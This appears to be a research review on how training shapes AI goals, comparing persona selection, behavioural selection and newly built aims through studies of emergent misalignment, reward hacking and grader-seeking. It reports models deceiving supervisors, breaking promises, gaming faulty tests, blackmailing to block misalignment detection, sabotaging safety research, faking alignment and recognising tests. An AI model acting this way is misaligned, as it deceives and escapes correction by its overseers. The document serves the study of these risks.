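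Goals, like skills, are hard to classify as new or reused when they combine several parts. Reward-seeking could combine an old pattern, such as a pupil writing for an examiner, with facts the model learned in training about how its answers are scored. Looking for old features inside the model helps somewhat more, but finding a feature for villains only shows that the model can represent a villain.

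### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, set out the view that training mostly selects among personas. The argument goes like this:

1. To predict text well, a base model has to model the people and characters in it, including what they want.
2. Each post-training example is evidence about one character, the Assistant, whose replies the model writes.
3. The model goes on to behave as that character would, including in situations that training never covered.

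Marks and colleagues compare the second step to updating beliefs on evidence. If $c$ is a character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the reply that training reinforces, then

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a competent helper, 1.9% to it being a careless programmer and 0.1% to it being a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, these characters would insert a security hole without mentioning it 1%, 30% and 60% of the time, respectively. One training example with a hidden hole raises the probability of the malicious character to 3.7%. After ten independent examples, it is 98%, and the model should then act maliciously even in conversations unrelated to code. If the user had asked for code with a hole in it, all three characters would have complied about equally often, so the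 probabilities would barely have changed.

Two general reasons support the view that reinforcement learning adapts an existing character instead of creating new goals. First, training tends to adapt mechanisms that already work, much as evolution turned one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. Second, nearly all post-training for assistants consists of conversations in which a knowledgeable, helpful person could plausibly have given the desired replies, so an existing character needs little change to produce them.

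In a stronger version of the view, the characters a model plays are also the only things in it that pursue goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure about that, and they think it goes somewhat too far to treat fine-tuning strictly as updating on evidence.

### Selecting whatever earns reward

Mallen and Shlegeris start from the training process instead of from characters:

1. Many patterns inside a model influence its actions, and some of them work as motives.
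2. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions.
3. Different motives can lead to the same rewarded actions.
4. Reward therefore rules out some motives without deciding among the rest.

Reinforcement learning often rewards other motives more than the ones developers intend. Suppose a few coding problems in a training set have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that aims to write correct code fails these tests, while one that aims to pass tests can succeed by special-casing the expected outputs. If some of the sampled answers do this, GRPO makes them more probable and the honest answers less probable. The two aims may earn the same reward on all the other problems, so training on those problems wouldn't counteract this change.

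Reinforcement learning only acts on answers that the model samples. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour than one would expect from the reward alone.

One account describes three kinds of motive that could earn the highest reward. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward, or at something close to it such as keeping its influence over the model's behaviour. A *schemer* has a different long-term aim, such as a world full of paperclips, and behaves well in training so that it reaches deployment with that aim intact. A *kludge* is a combination of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together happen to score well. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of rival hypotheses, includes a related possibility, that a model acquires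 goals such as knowledge or resources because they were correlated with reward during training.

All three kinds of motive can produce the same behaviour in training, but they lead to different behaviour later. A fitness-seeker probably keeps doing whatever the local incentives favour. A schemer seeks lasting power, because power helps with almost any long-term aim. A kludge's behaviour depends on which motives it combines, and it may not act very purposefully in an unfamiliar setting.

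Which of these motives training produces depends partly on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, meaning influences other than reward. Pretraining is one, so their account allows for persona selection. Simplicity may favour a single general motive over a bundle, and speed may favour quick rules of thumb over reasoning about long-term plans. They also mention that many different long-term aims would lead to scheming, which might make scheming more likely. A commenter on the post objects that counting possible aims proves nothing without an account of which aims neural networks tend to learn. That objection seems right, because networks sometimes learn to add even though there are far more ways to memorise a list of sums.

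### Aims that no character had

Reinforcement learning can produce purposeful behaviour without any characters to draw on, as it did with AlphaZero. Marks and colleagues accept this, and they use it to set out how long training could take a language model beyond its personas:

1. Reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour from scratch.
2. The more of it a model undergoes, the further the model moves from what pretraining left.
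3. Some tasks, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings, resemble nothing that a character in the pretraining text does.
4. Enough training on such tasks could therefore build aims that no character had.

A new goal can be simple. If a developer rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a livelier character. The switching serves to keep the user talking, even though none of the characters wants that. Marks and colleagues call this mechanism a router. Because it is so simple, they expect its goal to follow closely from the reward and to fail in situations unlike training. At the other extreme, the model would have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only as a mask. People in the field call this picture the shoggoth, after a monster from horror fiction.

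An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a preference outside the Assistant's role. In the prompt, a user asked the model to solve a dice problem if a coin landed heads and to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result about even odds.

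So post-training gave the model a bias that affected even the words it wrote for someone else. This could mean that the model itself has taken on preferences, or it could have a milder explanation, that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The three accounts predict different things:

| Account | What new goals should look like | What more reinforcement learning should do |
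|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | The goals of some character in the pretraining text | Change or refine the character |
| Behavioural selection | Anything that earns reward, including a goal of earning reward | Strengthen motives that earn more than the intended ones |
| Newly built aims | Close to the reward, with no matching character | Make conduct harder to explain by any character |

Post-training grew a great deal during 2025. Marks and colleagues had no sense that persona selection predicted assistants' behaviour any worse by the end of that year, though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

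### Insecure code and a toxic persona

The best evidence for persona selection comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts contained reminders of coding.

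Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code, but the code implied something different about the character writing it, as in the example with invented numbers.

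*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Some of the resulting models referred to other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona". A reward carries far less information than a worked example, yet it was enough to produce the effect. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

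The starting model mattered more for reinforcement learning than for imitation. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version under the same kind of reward, whereas safety training made little difference when GPT-4o learned from examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when the model generates its own training answers. That would make sense if reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already produces, since it can only strengthen behaviour that the model samples.

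To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model's activations on pretraining text. Among the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, they found ten that stood out for controlling the misconduct. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, activates in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misconduct. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

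Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature changed its behaviour, so the feature existed before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues believe that it formed in pretraining, and its response to pretraining text supports this. However, the original GPT-4o had already gone through post-training, so the steering test doesn't show that the base model used the feature in the same way. The method also favours old features, because it searches only a dictionary fitted to ordinary text before fine-tuning, which has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates. The experiment shows that steering an old feature is enough to produce or suppress much of the misconduct, but it doesn't rule out that training added something else.

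The misconduct was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of good medical answers cut them to 0.5%. That so few examples were enough suggests that the model stopped using a persona, more than that training had built a new goal and then removed it.

Misalignment may remain even when a model's answers to standard questions rarely show it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they used a system prompt to request answers as a Python string, 25% were misaligned, as were 22.3% of the answers from a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after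 the insecure code worked better than mixing the two, leaving 0.41% misaligned answers with the Python prompt and close to none without it.

By the definition used here, these models have not acquired a goal that holds across circumstances. They play a broadly malicious character when something in the prompt resembles the training data. Their misconduct is also too varied to amount to one goal. A model that praises dictators, recommends robbing a bank and gives bad medical advice is playing a consistent character, but these acts don't serve a common goal.

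### Learning to cheat

Insecure code is an artificial training set, but a model can also become misaligned in ordinary reinforcement learning by learning to exploit flaws in the scoring, or "reward hack". Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025, using programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that models that learned to cheat in that study also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

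MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but according to Dubiński and colleagues the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Ordinary safety training was less effective, removing the misalignment in chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

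Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong so that honest solutions would fail, and described the possible cheats in the prompt. One cheat was to exit the program before any test ran. They trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps and then measured misalignment in three ways. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour, the models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

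Twenty-four steps is very little training in which to build new goals, so the result favours selection. The reframed prompt favours persona selection in particular, because the reward was the same and only the meaning of the act had changed. Behavioural selection is compatible with this result but does not predict it from the reward alone. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested.

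The main experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* is harder for persona selection to explain. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could hold the reframing as a belief, without needing the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to approve of reward hacking when asked about it, defended the view in debates and judged its own cheating more leniently. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

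Marks and colleagues argued that documents about the Assistant should shape its character much as examples do. In one study they cite, a model that had only read that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Jose and Stastny propose that documents can add a new association but have difficulty overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In a further test, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did adopt those views when they learned to cheat. The persona account can incorporate this explanation, but it then needs a way to predict which associations documents can override.

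In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) examined where cheating comes from, using a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. When 1% of the SFT examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning later made the cheating common and spread it to other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a model with a bad habit without being the source of that habit. Jose and Stastny's cheats also had another source, since the prompt described them.

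### What the grader rewards

None of this shows whether long reinforcement learning gives a model the goal of pleasing its grader. Observation alone can't settle the question, because a model with the goal of helping and a model with the goal of scoring high behave the same way whenever the grader rewards help. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed to match.

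They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code, such as compact list comprehensions, and users who prefer the opposite style, explicit loops. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the share of programs with list comprehensions, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

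$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader prefers})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{users prefer})$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader and users because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether it was compared with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The relative influence of the other three changed much less, so the later models had not simply become better at acting on whatever they had read.

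In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

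Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats lying as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and planned "explicit deception". A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Training that specifically rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models that cheat on programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Switching the grader's preference changed the share of programs with list comprehensions by 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

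This is the most direct evidence in the dispute because it tests whether the supposed goal guides behaviour. When the model's beliefs about the grader changed, its coding style and honesty changed to match. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

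The evidence is limited to one long training run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents may also have had side effects, since both copies of the early model broke promises much less often after reading them. Højmark and colleagues think the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

It is also unclear whether the goal was new. The study doesn't include the base model, since even the earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning. Behavioural selection predicts the growth most directly, because attending to the grader raises reward on almost any task. Persona selection can explain it too, because pretraining text has many pupils who write for the examiner and employees who work to a target. If reinforcement learning selected one of these characters, it made an existing goal reliable. The test results would look much the same if the goal were one that no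 character had. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could prompt the base model to play an exam-taker and apply the same measure. If it followed the grader as closely as the late checkpoint does, over as wide a range of tasks, the case for a new goal would be weak.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers planted a goal in models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the researchers used invented documents to give the models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. The researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen the objective, whereas nobody chose one for the o3 checkpoints.

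### Reading a goal from conduct

Even a clear pattern of behavior can have several possible motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, gives reward hacking as an example. A model may cheat because it wants reward, because it has a few separate habits that were rewarded in training, or because it wants to survive training to pursue some later aim. A more capable model that wanted reward would look for new ways to get it, possibly including manipulation, while a model with separate habits probably wouldn't. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, because in both cases the model's behavior follows the grader.

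A model's behaviour can also change because its beliefs have changed. Suppose training penalises an honest model for not special-casing a faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the model may keep its goal of pleasing its developers but come to believe that they want special-casing. Convincing the model that they don't want this should stop the special-casing if it came from a false belief, but not if the model's goal is to pass tests.

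Tests also fail when a model recognises them. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it thinks graders will reward doing so. Anyone who saw only the result would have counted this as loyalty to users. The model's written reasoning revealed its motive, but models don't always write down what influences them. For that reason, Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants reward should take the offer, while a model that wants to keep its influence and a model with the goals its developers intended should both refuse.

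The evaluator METR investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Based on the agents' actions and reasoning, it judged in August 2026 that their main goal had been to find out how an evaluation was scored.

Internal measurements can narrow the possibilities. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited training tasks differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation had contributed to both. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes using a model's behaviour, explanations and internal traces together to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows.

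Nobody can safely create the circumstances that would show whether a model has the goals that matter most to safety. To learn whether a model would take power if it could, developers would have to give it a real opportunity. They can stage a fake one, but a model that recognizes the test may decline even if it would take a real one.
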